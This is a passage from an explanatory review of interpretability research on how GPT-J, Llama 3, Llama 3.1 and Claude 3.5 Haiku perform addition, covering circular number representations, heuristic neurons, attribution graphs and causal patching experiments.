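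GPT-J's neurons follow this division on average. In the earlier MLPs, the terms in a and b account for most of the fit, and from layer 19 on, the terms in a+b do. Later neurons also have more direct effect. About 700 of the 4,587 neurons produce 80% of the group's direct effect, and 84% of those 700 are in layer 19 or later.

To test the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the selected neurons with the fitted values and kept all other neurons at their averages. Performance was about 75% of what the same neurons achieved with their real inputs. The neurons with the largest total effects fitted the formula best.

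This is good evidence that the neurons respond to positions on the circles, but weaker evidence for how the model gets from two helices to one. The formula uses a+b as well as a and b, so it gives the late neurons the correct sum whether or not the early neurons have computed it. A more direct test would replace only the early neurons' inputs, using only their terms in a and b, and check whether the rest of the network still produces the right answer.

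### Why GPT-J is so often wrong by ten

GPT-J gets 19.5% of the sums wrong. In more than half of these cases it still outputs a number, usually one that is exactly 10 too low or too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered whether these errors occur because GPT-J fails to carry when it builds helix(a+b), or because it builds the helix correctly but misreads it.

Forgetting to carry would turn 17 + 95 into 102 instead of 112, but it could not affect 15 + 93, because 5 + 3 is less than 10. If forgotten carries caused the low answers, those answers should occur mainly when the last digits add up to 10 or more. A chi-squared test, which checks whether two groups differ by more than chance, showed no significant tendency. GPT-J gave at least 440 answers that were too low by 10, enough for the test to detect a strong tendency. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that carrying is not the problem. The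 result is also evidence against the idea that GPT-J adds digit by digit and occasionally drops a carry, which would explain the same errors without any circles.

They then examined how the 693 neurons with the largest direct effects influence the logits. Using the logit lens, they found that each neuron typically raises and lowers the logits of the numbers 0 to 198 in a periodic pattern that is too complicated to describe with a simple wave. For example, a neuron whose input depends mainly on a+b with period 10 often produces a pattern with period 10 in the logits.

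A period of 200 was also surprisingly common. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that it may separate answers below 100 from answers of 100 or more. This would resolve the tie between 8 and 108, because numbers 100 apart lie on opposite sides of a circle of period 200.

In the complete model's final logits, the most common dominant period is 10, so the logits of 98 and 118 are the closest to that of 108. The bias towards smaller numbers, which favours 98 over 118, appears in almost every problem as a slight decline in the logits from small numbers to large ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this decline also explains why GPT-J makes more mistakes with large numbers.

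The error pattern is well supported, since Zhou and colleagues also found that most of GPT-J's errors are multiples of ten. It is less certain that these errors arise because GPT-J misreads a correct helix. On the circle of period 100, 98 lies only 36 degrees from 108, so MLPs that placed the sum slightly wrong on this circle would cause the same errors even without a carry error. Testing which explanation is right would require inspecting helix(a+b) on prompts that GPT-J answers incorrectly, but the patching experiments used only prompts that it answers correctly.

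### Why not add along a line?

The table for 15 + 93 shows that the linear component gives the right total without an MLP, so it is surprising that a model would use circles for ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J does so because its linear component is too imprecise.

To test addition along a straight line, they fitted a line to the first 50 principal components of the number vectors after layer 0. They counted a sum as correct if adding the two numbers' positions gave a point closest to the true answer's position. Fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 were correct.

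A rough calculation shows why the line adds badly despite its close fit. Its R² of 0.997 leaves 0.3% of the variance unexplained, which for the numbers 0 to 99 means a typical error of about 1.6. Adding two numbers with independent errors of this size gives a typical error of about 2.2. The sum rounds to the right whole number only if its error is below 0.5, which happens about 18% of the time if the errors are normally distributed.

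Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that the circles work as an error-correcting code, which uses extra information to recover the right value from an imprecise signal. They compare the line to a slide rule and the circles to decimal digits. A reader only has to recognise each digit, instead of estimating an exact position as on a slide rule. They also describe digits as a kind of helix, with periods of 10, 100 and so on.

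They call the results preliminary. The line comes from vectors near the start of the network, and the test leaves out any sharpening by later layers. The GPT-2-XL that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch got most sums right without short waves, so a network can learn to represent size much more precisely than GPT-J's line does. But its near misses were the kind of error that short waves would correct. The conjecture explains what a model gains from circles, but greater accuracy doesn't prove that training produced them for this purpose.

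### Is it the Clock algorithm?

Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence is strongest for the start and end of the computation. GPT-J uses the angles of a and b at the number tokens and, later, the angles of a+b at the last token. The conversion between them happens mainly in a few MLPs in the middle layers. The name "Clock algorithm" fits GPT-J reasonably well if it means any method that starts with the angles of two numbers and ends with the angle of their sum.

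In the small transformers, however, the name "Clock" refers to a particular way of combining the angles, by multiplying sines and cosines as in the angle-addition identities. Kantamneni and Tegmark assume that GPT-J uses these identities too, but they could not isolate this step in the model. They note that networks can implement such details in many ways, and they cite the Pizza algorithm to caution that even one-layer transformers have more than one solution.

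Their measurements don't rule out a Pizza-like method in GPT-J. A neuron whose input is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* could be part of either algorithm. GPT-J's heads copy and its MLPs combine, which resembles the small networks with constant attention, most of which learned the Pizza. The resemblance is limited, because those networks could pass only the sum of two vectors to the MLP, while GPT-J's heads can write the two helices into separate directions. Zhong and colleagues' two measures for distinguishing the algorithms might help. A Pizza-like method should become less reliable on a given circle when *a* and *b* lie nearly opposite each other on it, but Kantamneni and Tegmark did not test for this.

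Nikankin and colleagues instead describe the same model's neurons as a bag of heuristics, responding to patterns such as an even first number or a sum within a certain range. In GPT-J, switching off neurons whose patterns matched a prompt reduced accuracy more than switching off the same number of randomly chosen ones. The two accounts overlap, since a neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 8 has a periodic input and also implements a heuristic. They differ on whether the neurons jointly compute an angle or each promote a set of answers.

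The 75% result can't be used to distinguish between them. The neuron formula includes three of the five periods that make up a last-digit detector, so it would capture much, but not all, of such a detector. It leaves out periods 3.33 and 2.5. Zhou and colleagues found a spike at 2.5 in GPT-J's layer outputs, which suggests that at least one of the missing waves matters.

The results also come from conditions in which GPT-J adds two-digit numbers well, so the proposed circuit describes only those cases. Kantamneni and Tegmark added an instruction to the prompt because GPT-J did much worse without one. On bare prompts such as "15+93=", Mamidanna and colleagues measured 55.9% accuracy for numbers up to 100, and Nikankin and colleagues measured 23% for numbers up to 300.

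Feucht and colleagues, who later traced the combining step to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, argue that earlier research had not shown how models compute with these shapes. That criticism is fair for the combining step, but it undervalues the experiments on heads, MLPs and neuron inputs, which located the step in GPT-J and ruled out many other places for it.

Llama 3.1 8B is also the model Kantamneni and Tegmark are least confident about, because the fit at its last token is weaker. They suspect that its gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two separate inputs, allow other methods of addition. Some of the important neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in the closely related Llama 3 8B respond in ways that Kantamneni and Tegmark did not see in GPT-J. In a post accompanying their paper, Kantamneni and Tegmark write that language models probably combine several algorithms for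 addition.

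## Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku: heuristics and lookup tables

Two groups have described addition in language models without starting from circular representations of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that models combine many simple rules, each stored in single neurons, rather than using a general algorithm or recalling memorized answers. Researchers at Anthropic traced individual calculations through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the company released in October 2024. They found that the model roughly estimates the sum and, in parallel, uses a lookup table for last digits.

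### The arithmetic circuit in Llama 3

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without further training. They report most results for Llama 3 8B, which solves 97% of additions with numbers up to 300. Their prompts are bare calculations, such as "226-68=", and cover addition, subtraction, multiplication and whole-number division.

To find the important components, the researchers patched in outputs from an unrelated prompt, such as "21+17=", and measured how far the probabilities moved from 158, the right answer, towards 38, the answer to the unrelated prompt. MLPs had larger effects than attention heads. Six heads were enough for addition, while multiplication needed twenty. Three heads are used in all four operations. Each copies one part of the prompt (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the last token, much as GPT-J's heads copy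 the two helices.

The model kept 96% of its performance, on a measure based on the correct answer's logit, when the researchers set everything outside the circuit to its average output. Linear probes could read the answer only at the last token, from layer 16 on, so the researchers looked for the calculation in the MLPs of the last 16 layers. About 200 neurons in each of these MLPs, or 1.5%, accounted for nearly all of the calculation. That makes 3,200 neurons for each operation, roughly 45% of them unique to that operation.

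### Neurons as simple rules

Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activation of these neurons for all pairs of numbers and saw recurring patterns, which they sorted into five types:

| Type | When the neuron responds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | Results from 150 to 180 |
| Residue | A number or the result has a certain residue | First number has residue 2 mod 5 |
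| Digit pattern | The digits match a template | Results with 5 as the tens digit |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same | Raises the logit of 0 in subtraction |
| Several results | The result is one of a few unrelated values (division only) | Results 4, 5 and 7 |

Some neurons directly raise the logits of matching answers. One neuron in the last layer responds to sums in the 250s, and the ten number tokens it promotes most are 250 to 259. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers and pass information to later layers. The first MLP already computes such information at the number tokens, where one neuron responds to numbers ending in 8 and another to numbers above 100.

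An automatic procedure then matched neurons to rules. If a rule covers k prompts, the procedure takes the k prompts that activate the neuron most, and the neuron counts as implementing the rule if the rule covers at least 60% of them. For rules about the result, the procedure first multiplies the activation by the logit that the neuron's output weights give to the right answer. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons implement at least one rule. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the types of rule by eye, so the list reflects patterns that people find easy to recognise.

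### Removing the rules that fit a prompt

Two ablation experiments tested whether the rules affect the model's answers. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all neurons that implement a given rule, then tested 100 prompts that the rule covers and 100 that it does not. The intact model had solved all 200. Accuracy on the covered prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on the others. The model still solved most covered prompts because several rules support each answer and because some neurons do not respond to every prompt they should.

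In the second experiment, they chose the neurons separately for each prompt. For 226 − 68, for example, these included neurons for an even first number and for results between 150 and 180. Switching off the best-matching neurons reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit the prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

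These experiments show that a neuron's pattern predicts which calculations depend on it, but they are not evidence against the Clock. If a neuron's activation follows a smooth wave that peaks at sums ending in 8, the neuron contributes most to those sums, and removing it should reduce accuracy on them most.

Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answers correctly with 50 that it gets wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, contrary to the researchers' suspicion that the model lacks rules for difficult prompts. The neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support on those prompts. This explains little by itself, since a wrong answer means almost by definition that the right one received too little support. It also does not predict which wrong number the model will give, whereas in GPT-J the near tie between numbers ten apart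 on the circles does predict this.

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, so the researchers could check whether the rules had replaced an earlier method. The rules accumulated gradually from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. At each stage, the neurons that survived into the final model accounted for 79% of the rules' contribution on average. The researchers found no sign of an earlier phase of memorization like the one in Nanda and colleagues' small transformer. However, step 23,000 was also the first stage with good arithmetic, so they cannot rule out a different method before then.

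### Tracing a calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Single neurons in large models often respond to several unrelated things, so Anthropic's researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of Claude's MLPs with 30 million new units. Training penalises the transcoder for using many units at once, so only about 235 are active at a typical token. Anthropic calls these units features, but they are not Fourier features. Most respond to a recognisable topic, word or pattern.

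The researchers then compute an attribution graph for one prompt. The graph shows how much each active unit contributes to later units and to the answer. To build it, they keep Claude's attention weights fixed, add error terms wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLPs, remove weak connections and group similar units by hand. Because the graph describes the substitute network, they test it by changing the same units' contributions in Claude itself.

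Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from those successful cases.

### Two paths to 36 + 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph splits into two main paths. In the table, an underscore stands for any digit.

| Stage | Approximate size | Last digit |
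|---|---|---|
| Numbers | One near 36, one near 60 | _6 and _9 |
| Lookup | Near 36 plus near 60 | _6 + _9 |
| Sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

Both paths are needed to determine that the answer is 95. The nearest other numbers ending in 5 are 85 and 105, 7 and 13 away from the estimate of 92. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would also lead to 95. Zhou and colleagues found a similar division in GPT-2-XL, where long waves set the rough size and short waves set the residue.

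The lookup stage is necessary because of how a unit combines its inputs. When information about a and b first meets at the last token, a unit receives one contribution from a and another from b, which simply add up. It follows that

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4).

Suppose a unit's input is the sum of one contribution from each number, and the unit is active whenever that input is positive. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its inputs for those two problems have a positive total. Its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, because they use the same four contributions. At least one of them must therefore be positive, so the unit also responds to a sum of 4 or 6. Such a unit can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step. It needs earlier units that detect particular combinations, and it can then respond to all the combinations with the same sum. The same limit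 applies to ordinary neurons with a single input, which fits the order in GPT-J, where neurons respond first to waves in a and b and later to waves in a+b. A gated neuron, as in Llama, multiplies two inputs and can avoid this limit.

To test the graph, Anthropic's researchers reversed the sign of selected units' contributions in Claude. Reversing the units for a number ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact. Claude then answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size and looked up 9 + 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the units for 9 should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91. Reversing the rough-size units for the two numbers weakened the size path but not the last-digit path. When the researchers reversed the lookup units for _6 + _9, Claude spread its probability over about five neighbouring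 numbers.

The interventions are stronger evidence that the two paths are separate than that any particular label is correct. Reversing a unit pushes against its usual effect instead of just removing it, so Claude may end up in a state it never reaches in normal use. The detailed interventions also cover only one sum.

### The same lookup outside arithmetic

The lookup unit for _6 + _9 is also active in text that contains no sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a list of astronomical measurements. One measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so Claude predicted that this one would end at minute 45. The unit was also active in a financial table whose cost column rose by a regular amount.

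In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, Claude had to predict the year volume 36 appeared. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 36 + 1959 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the unit for _6 + _9 with the one for _9 + _9, Claude predicted 1998. This is good evidence that Claude uses the same lookup in citations and ordinary sums, but it doesn't show how Claude recognises that a citation calls for addition.

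A lookup result can also serve as an intermediate value. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the units for 4 + 5 promote 9 as an answer by default. Other units detect the multiplication that follows, and together with the units for 4 + 5 they lead to the answer 27.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for a one-word answer to 36 + 59, then asked how it got 95. Claude described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The graph for the one-word answer had the same lookup and sum units as before. Claude's explanation is right about looking up 6 + 9, but the graph has no step that carries a 1, and the tens digit comes from the rough estimate. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

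### A last-digit detector is a sum of waves

A lookup table seems very different from a set of circles. Yet a last-digit detector, like any pattern that repeats every ten numbers, is a sum of harmonics. Take a neuron that equals 1 when n has residue r mod 10 and 0 otherwise. Its activation is

detector(n) = (1/10) · Σ cos(2πk(n−r)/10), summed over k = 0, …, 9.

If n has residue r, every cosine is 1, and the average of the ten is 1. If n has any other residue, the ten angles are spread evenly around the circle and their cosines cancel. On whole numbers, the waves for k and 10−k are identical, so the sum reduces to a constant and five waves. Here is the result for a detector of numbers ending in 8:

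| n | Constant | T = 10 | T = 5 | T = 3.33 | T = 2.5 | T = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 109 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.16 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 110 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.16 | −0.16 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 113 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |

Spikes at these periods are therefore not enough to show whether a model uses circles or a table. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), for example, interprets the circles in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B as codes for individual decimal digits.

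The conversion also works in reverse, since ten detectors can add up to any wave of period 10. The two descriptions are like two sets of axes for the same space. They differ in substance only if a model uses just part of that space, or if its neurons' responses are much simpler to describe one way than the other.

### One neuron, two descriptions

The method behind each rival account is biased toward that account's description. For example, a neuron's activation might follow a smooth wave of period 10 in the first number and peak at numbers ending in 8. The 10% of prompts that activate it most are then exactly those whose first number ends in 8. Nikankin and colleagues' procedure would classify this neuron as perfectly matching a last-digit rule, because it does not measure how the activation falls off below that top group.

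Conversely, the wave formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J's neurons would explain 56% of the variance of a neuron that is really a digit detector.

The transcoder has the opposite bias, because a penalty on active units favors dividing a smooth wave into many narrow units. A smooth wave is positive for about half of all numbers, while a detector for _6 + _9 is active for only one pair of last digits in a hundred. Anthropic's researchers accept that their units may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

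A neuron can also fit both descriptions at once, because Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled its input and Nikankin and colleagues classified its output. Suppose a neuron receives

cos(2π(a−6)/10) + cos(2π(b−9)/10) − 1.9

and outputs zero for negative inputs. For numbers ending in 6 and 9, the cosines add up to 2 and the neuron is active. If either last digit changes by one, they add up to at most 1.81 and it stays silent. Its input consists of two smooth waves, and its output is one entry in a lookup table.

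With one such neuron for each of the hundred pairs of last digits, an MLP could write the angle of the sum onto a circle. If the neurons had lower thresholds, each would respond to more pairs and the MLP would need fewer of them. In this sense, a lookup table and smooth angle addition are two ends of one range, and a model's place on it depends on how many neurons it uses and how sharply they respond. Yip and colleagues' small networks are near the smooth end, since their neurons cut off only the lower half of a wave and together approximate an integral. Feucht and colleagues found 28 addition neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which is too few for a full table of digit pairs.

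*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) similarly links heuristics to larger structures, suggesting that heuristic neurons may be parts of separate circuits for each digit of the result. It examines neurons in layers 15 to 24 of Llama 3 8B that best distinguish the values of one digit. A neuron for results from 900 to 999 belongs to the group for the hundreds digit, and a neuron for even results to the group for the units digit. The evidence comes from a small, qualitative sample.

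In the philosophy paper *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) call Claude's method for 36 + 59 a coalition, because each path supplies a constraint and only their combination gives the answer. They describe the circles in Llama 3.1 8B as a general algorithm, but note that these are also parallel computations that are ambiguous in isolation. On this reading, whether a model has "an algorithm" depends partly on whether one describes the parts or what they do together.

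### Observations that could tell them apart

Researchers can still test these descriptions against each other, for example by checking which harmonics appear. A table with ten unrelated entries produces equally high spikes at all five periods. Zhou and colleagues' GPT-2-XL had spikes at 10, 5, 2.5 and 2 when it added, but a spike at 3.33 appeared only in the version trained on multiplication. This is evidence against a plain table of ten digits, and also against smooth circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 alone, which would produce no spike at 2.5. A mixture of parity rules, rules for residues mod 5 and a smooth wave of period 10 would produce exactly the four spikes seen in addition, because a detector for residues mod 5 consists of waves with periods 5 and 2.5.

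Probes can measure how many dimensions a code occupies, but they need careful design. Fu and colleagues describe two kinds: one separates ten residues in up to nine dimensions, and the other, a circular probe, uses two. A plain lookup table passes both, because a linear map can place ten unrelated vectors anywhere, including on a circle. A stricter test would be to remove the directions for periods 10, 5 and 2 and check whether a probe can still read the last digit. The probe could still read it from a full table, which also has waves of periods 3.33 and 2.5, but not from a code that has only the three removed periods.

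Kantamneni and Tegmark came close to this test when they removed the helix from GPT-J's number vectors and addition failed. But this also removed the line and the circle of period 100, so the loss of size information could explain the failure. Their patching results are more informative because the helix kept most of the full vector's effect without periods 3.33 and 2.5. GPT-J can therefore add without most of the components that would make a digit code sharp.

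Digit detectors and periodic waves also differ in how smoothly they change between residues. A detector for numbers ending in 8 gives 0 for 109, while a wave of period 10 with the same peak gives 0.81. Researchers could measure this by plotting each neuron's average activation against the last digit, before and after its nonlinear function. Kantamneni and Tegmark's fits are evidence of smooth inputs in GPT-J, but they do not show how sharp the outputs are.

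The most direct test would be to rotate one circle while leaving the others alone. Suppose the last token represents 108 and a researcher rotates the circle of period 10 by half a turn, to the position of numbers ending in 3. If the model adds up the scores from circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 with equal weight, the score for 108 drops from 4 to 2. The highest scores now go to 104 and 112, with 3.09, followed by 102 and 114, with 3.05, because these numbers are even and end in a digit next to 3. The model's answers should therefore mostly be off by 4 or 6. If the model instead uses a table with strict thresholds, the input to its detector for 8 would fall from 1 to 0.6, and no other detector's input would rise above 0.4. With thresholds of 0.9, no detector would respond, and the errors should spread over all numbers of about the right size.

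Turning all the circles gradually from 108 to 109 would show whether the logits change smoothly or in steps. Gupta and colleagues found steps when they did this with weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues' steering leaves both questions open for sums, because they moved several circles together, aimed only at whole numbers and enlarged the circles tenfold.

Some components that researchers have found do not fit the helix. Claude has units for numbers of any length that begin with 9 or 95, so these units respond to a number's written form rather than its position on a circle. In Llama 3 8B, a neuron that matters for subtraction promotes 96, 192, 288 and other multiples of 8, a period missing from Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula. Such components are evidence that the Clock does not fully describe the models' arithmetic, though they do not refute it as an account of how the models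 find most sums.

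## Llama 3.1: the neurons that add, for numbers and for months

Llama 3.1 8B can work out that six months after August is February. Feucht and colleagues found that it does this by adding ordinary numbers. August is the eighth month, so the model adds 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. It doesn't use modular addition with a period of 12, even though its vectors for the twelve months lie on a circle, where February is half a turn from August. The model handles weekdays and times of day in the same way, and a small group of neurons does much of the adding in all these tasks and in plain sums.

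Llama's errors are a first hint that it doesn't add months and hours by moving around a circle, where the step from December to January would be no harder than any other. Feucht and colleagues tested offsets of up to two full cycles, such as 24 months or 48 hours. Llama answered every question about months and hours correctly when the sum stayed within the first cycle, as in "three months after June" (3 + 6 = 9). When the sum went past the end of the cycle, its accuracy fell to 55% for months and 61% for hours.

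The hint is weak by itself, because Engels and colleagues found that the closely related Llama 3 8B answered almost every month question correctly, including those that go past December. They used a different prompt and offsets of at most twelve months, and they compared only the logits of valid answers.

### Where the two inputs meet

To add, the model has to bring the month and the offset together at the last token. Once both are there, patching the entire vector moves both at once, so it can't show where each one is stored. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS looks for a small subspace that holds only one of the two.

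The researcher first states what a successful swap should do. Take the prompts "six months after October" and "two months after April". If a subspace holds the starting month, copying its contents from the first prompt into the second should change the answer to December, two months after October. The copied vector is

h = h₂ + R(Rᵀh₁ − Rᵀh₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are the vectors from the first and second prompts, and the k columns of R span the subspace. Everything outside the subspace stays as it was. Gradient descent adjusts R until as many pairs of prompts as possible give the predicted answer, while the language model's own weights remain fixed. The share of new pairs that give the predicted answer is the interchange accuracy.

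Feucht and colleagues trained such subspaces on 3,584 pairs per task and tested them on 512 others. They repeated the search before and after the MLP in every layer, with up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and addition. The table shows the best results around the MLP in layer 18 (layers are numbered 0 to 31).

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
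|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Immediately after the layer 18 MLP, the interchange accuracy for the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points. The two inputs are available separately before this MLP and the result is available after it, so the MLP probably combines them. The evidence is less clear for plain addition, where the search could separate a from b in only about 60% of pairs.

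A subspace that seems to hold a result may instead hold the inputs used to compute it. Geiger and colleagues found this in a model that judged whether one word implies another, where the subspace for the judgement contained separate representations of the two words. In Llama, the sharp drop after layer 18 is evidence against this, because if the subspace still contained both inputs, researchers should be able to swap them one at a time.

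*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how DAS can also find a subspace that the model doesn't normally use. This can happen when one direction varies with the month but has no effect on later layers, while another would affect the answer but normally stays constant. A patch along the diagonal between them uses the variation in the first to change the second, so the answer changes as if the diagonal stored the month.

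Comparing the result with a patch of the whole vector helps to detect this. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which patching one direction reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, although patching the entire MLP that contained the direction did not reduce the preference at all.

Patching whole vectors in Llama agrees with DAS where the two can be compared. When Feucht and colleagues copied the last token's vector at layer 15 from one weekday question to another, the second question's answer matched the first question's offset and its own starting weekday in 81% of cases. From about layer 18, the same patch transferred the entire answer. A whole-vector patch at the last token cannot isolate the starting weekday, because the offset reaches that token before the weekday does.

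The weekday and month circles also appear in the wrong place for the model to add by moving around them. Probes found the circles at the token for the starting day or month in every layer, but could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the sum became available.

### Moving sums between tasks

If Llama turns "six months after August" into 6 + 8, the sum should be interchangeable with the one from an ordinary addition prompt. To test this, Feucht and colleagues joined the result subspaces of the two tasks and copied the contents from one prompt to the other, in both directions. They had trained each subspace on only one task, without rewarding transfer between them, so a successful transfer is less likely to be an artefact of DAS.

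Researchers first copied the sum from "6+8=" into questions about months and expected the answer February, because counting 14 months from January wraps around to the second month. At layer 18, copying from addition prompts produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, this was about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly without intervention. The model did not output the number 14, so later layers must have converted the sum into a month.

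Feucht and colleagues also copied the internal state in the opposite direction, from month questions into addition prompts. The model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. It gave different numbers for sums of 3 and 15, even though both lead to March and would be the same point on a circle of 12. Its internal state therefore still contained the full sum at layer 18, before any reduction to twelve months.

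This patch can also show that Llama computed the right sum even when its answer was wrong. For example, Llama fails on "twenty months after October", but the patch revealed the correct sum, 30. Across the month questions that Llama got wrong, 63% of the interventions revealed the correct sum, which is roughly the success rate for month questions in general. The sum therefore seems to be about as reliable when Llama answers incorrectly as when it answers correctly, and most of these errors probably arise when the model converts the sum into a month.

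The extra 100 is a regular side effect, already seen with 14 and 114. The higher number sometimes ranks above the lower one, and the same side effect appears with weekdays and hours. Feucht and colleagues suggest that calendar questions never require a hundreds digit.

This is consistent with the circles, where numbers that differ by 100 fall on the same points. It is also consistent with the separate digit circuits that *Modular Arithmetic* describes, since a patch that supplies only the units and tens would leave the hundreds digit undetermined.

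Alternatively, the hundreds digit may come from the addition prompt that receives the patch. That prompt's sum can be as high as 200, and some information about the size of the sum may lie outside the patched subspace. If so, 114 should appear mainly when the original sum was above 100.

Weekdays fit the account less well, because they have no standard numbering. Sums copied from weekday questions came out 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 rather than 1. In the steering experiment described below, however, the results were most consistent when Saturday counted as 0, and Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this. The two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, which falls at the same point as 0 on all the circles they steered for weekdays (periods 2, 5 and 10).

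### Steering the sum

The patching experiments show that Llama stores a sum, but not in what form. Feucht and colleagues found some evidence about the form by training probes on plain additions to read the sum's angle at the last token. Periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 stood out clearly from about layer 15. The signal at longer periods was strong but spread over many neighbouring values, and 50 and 100 were chosen partly because they fit decimal notation.

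The same probes revealed circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 when applied to questions about months, hours and weekdays. This is the clearest sign that the sum is in decimal form, because a calculation based on calendar and clock cycles would use periods of 12 for months, 24 for hours and 7 for weekdays.

To test whether the model uses these circles, the researchers moved the sum to a new value n′. For each period T, they measured the radius r at which the current point lies and replaced the point with

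α·r·( cos(2πn′/T), sin(2πn′/T) ).

With α = 1, this would only turn the point to a new angle, but the researchers used α = 10, which also moved it to ten times the natural radius. Averaged over all prompts, most of the probability moved to the answers that match the new sum, in plain addition and in all three calendar tasks.

Even then, the effect varied by prompt. Steering worked for most targets in "seven months after January" but largely failed in "three months after January". Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. An unnaturally strong push can show that these directions can control the answer, but not that they do so at their normal strength. The patches between tasks provide some of the missing evidence, because they insert values that the model itself produced.

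### Twenty-eight neurons

Each neuron in Llama's gated MLPs multiplies two values. For an input vector h, it adds the following to the residual stream:

SiLU(g·h) × (u·h) × d.

The gate vector g and the "up" vector u each extract one value from h, and the output vector d sets the direction of the neuron's output. GPT-J's neurons have only one input. SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero.

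Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors point into the result subspaces that DAS had found. They scored each neuron by the length of its output vector's projection onto the subspace, divided by the vector's full length. For addition, 28 of the roughly 14,000 neurons (0.2%) scored above 0.4, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. A random vector would score about 0.06 in a subspace of this size. The 28 included all the neurons that passed the threshold for months (16) and weekdays (15), and all but one of the 26 that passed it for hours.

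They then set either these 28 neurons or all the others in layer 18 to zero, leaving the other layers intact. In another test, they reversed the sign of the 28 neurons. The calendar rows cover offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Sign reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
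| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |

The 28 neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution to these tasks. Without them, the model still gets about a quarter of the sums right, far more than by chance, so they don't do all of its addition. Setting these neurons to zero is also less disruptive than zeroing is in many ablations, because most of them vary between positive and negative values.

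The result holds better for some phrasings than for others. On questions about a birthday in a given number of months, removing the 28 addition neurons cut accuracy from 51% to 34%, while keeping only those neurons in the layer left it at 52%. On questions about the time of a flight, removing them cut accuracy from 39% to 23%, and keeping only them cut it to 20%, so the rest of the layer matters as much as the addition neurons for that prompt.

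Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found similar sharing in Llama 3 8B using the bag-of-heuristics account. They ranked neurons separately for bare sums, Python code and word problems, and found a core set common to all three. In every format, layer 19 was the first layer where a linear probe could read the answer more than half the time, which is consistent with the calculation taking place mostly in layer 18.

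Naganna and colleagues also took sums that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about the top 50 neurons per layer repaired more than 97% of the failed additions. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit. But the late layers they patched also carry the finished answer, so the repair may show only that the model stores the answer in the same form for both formats.

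### 18 + 4 on the circles

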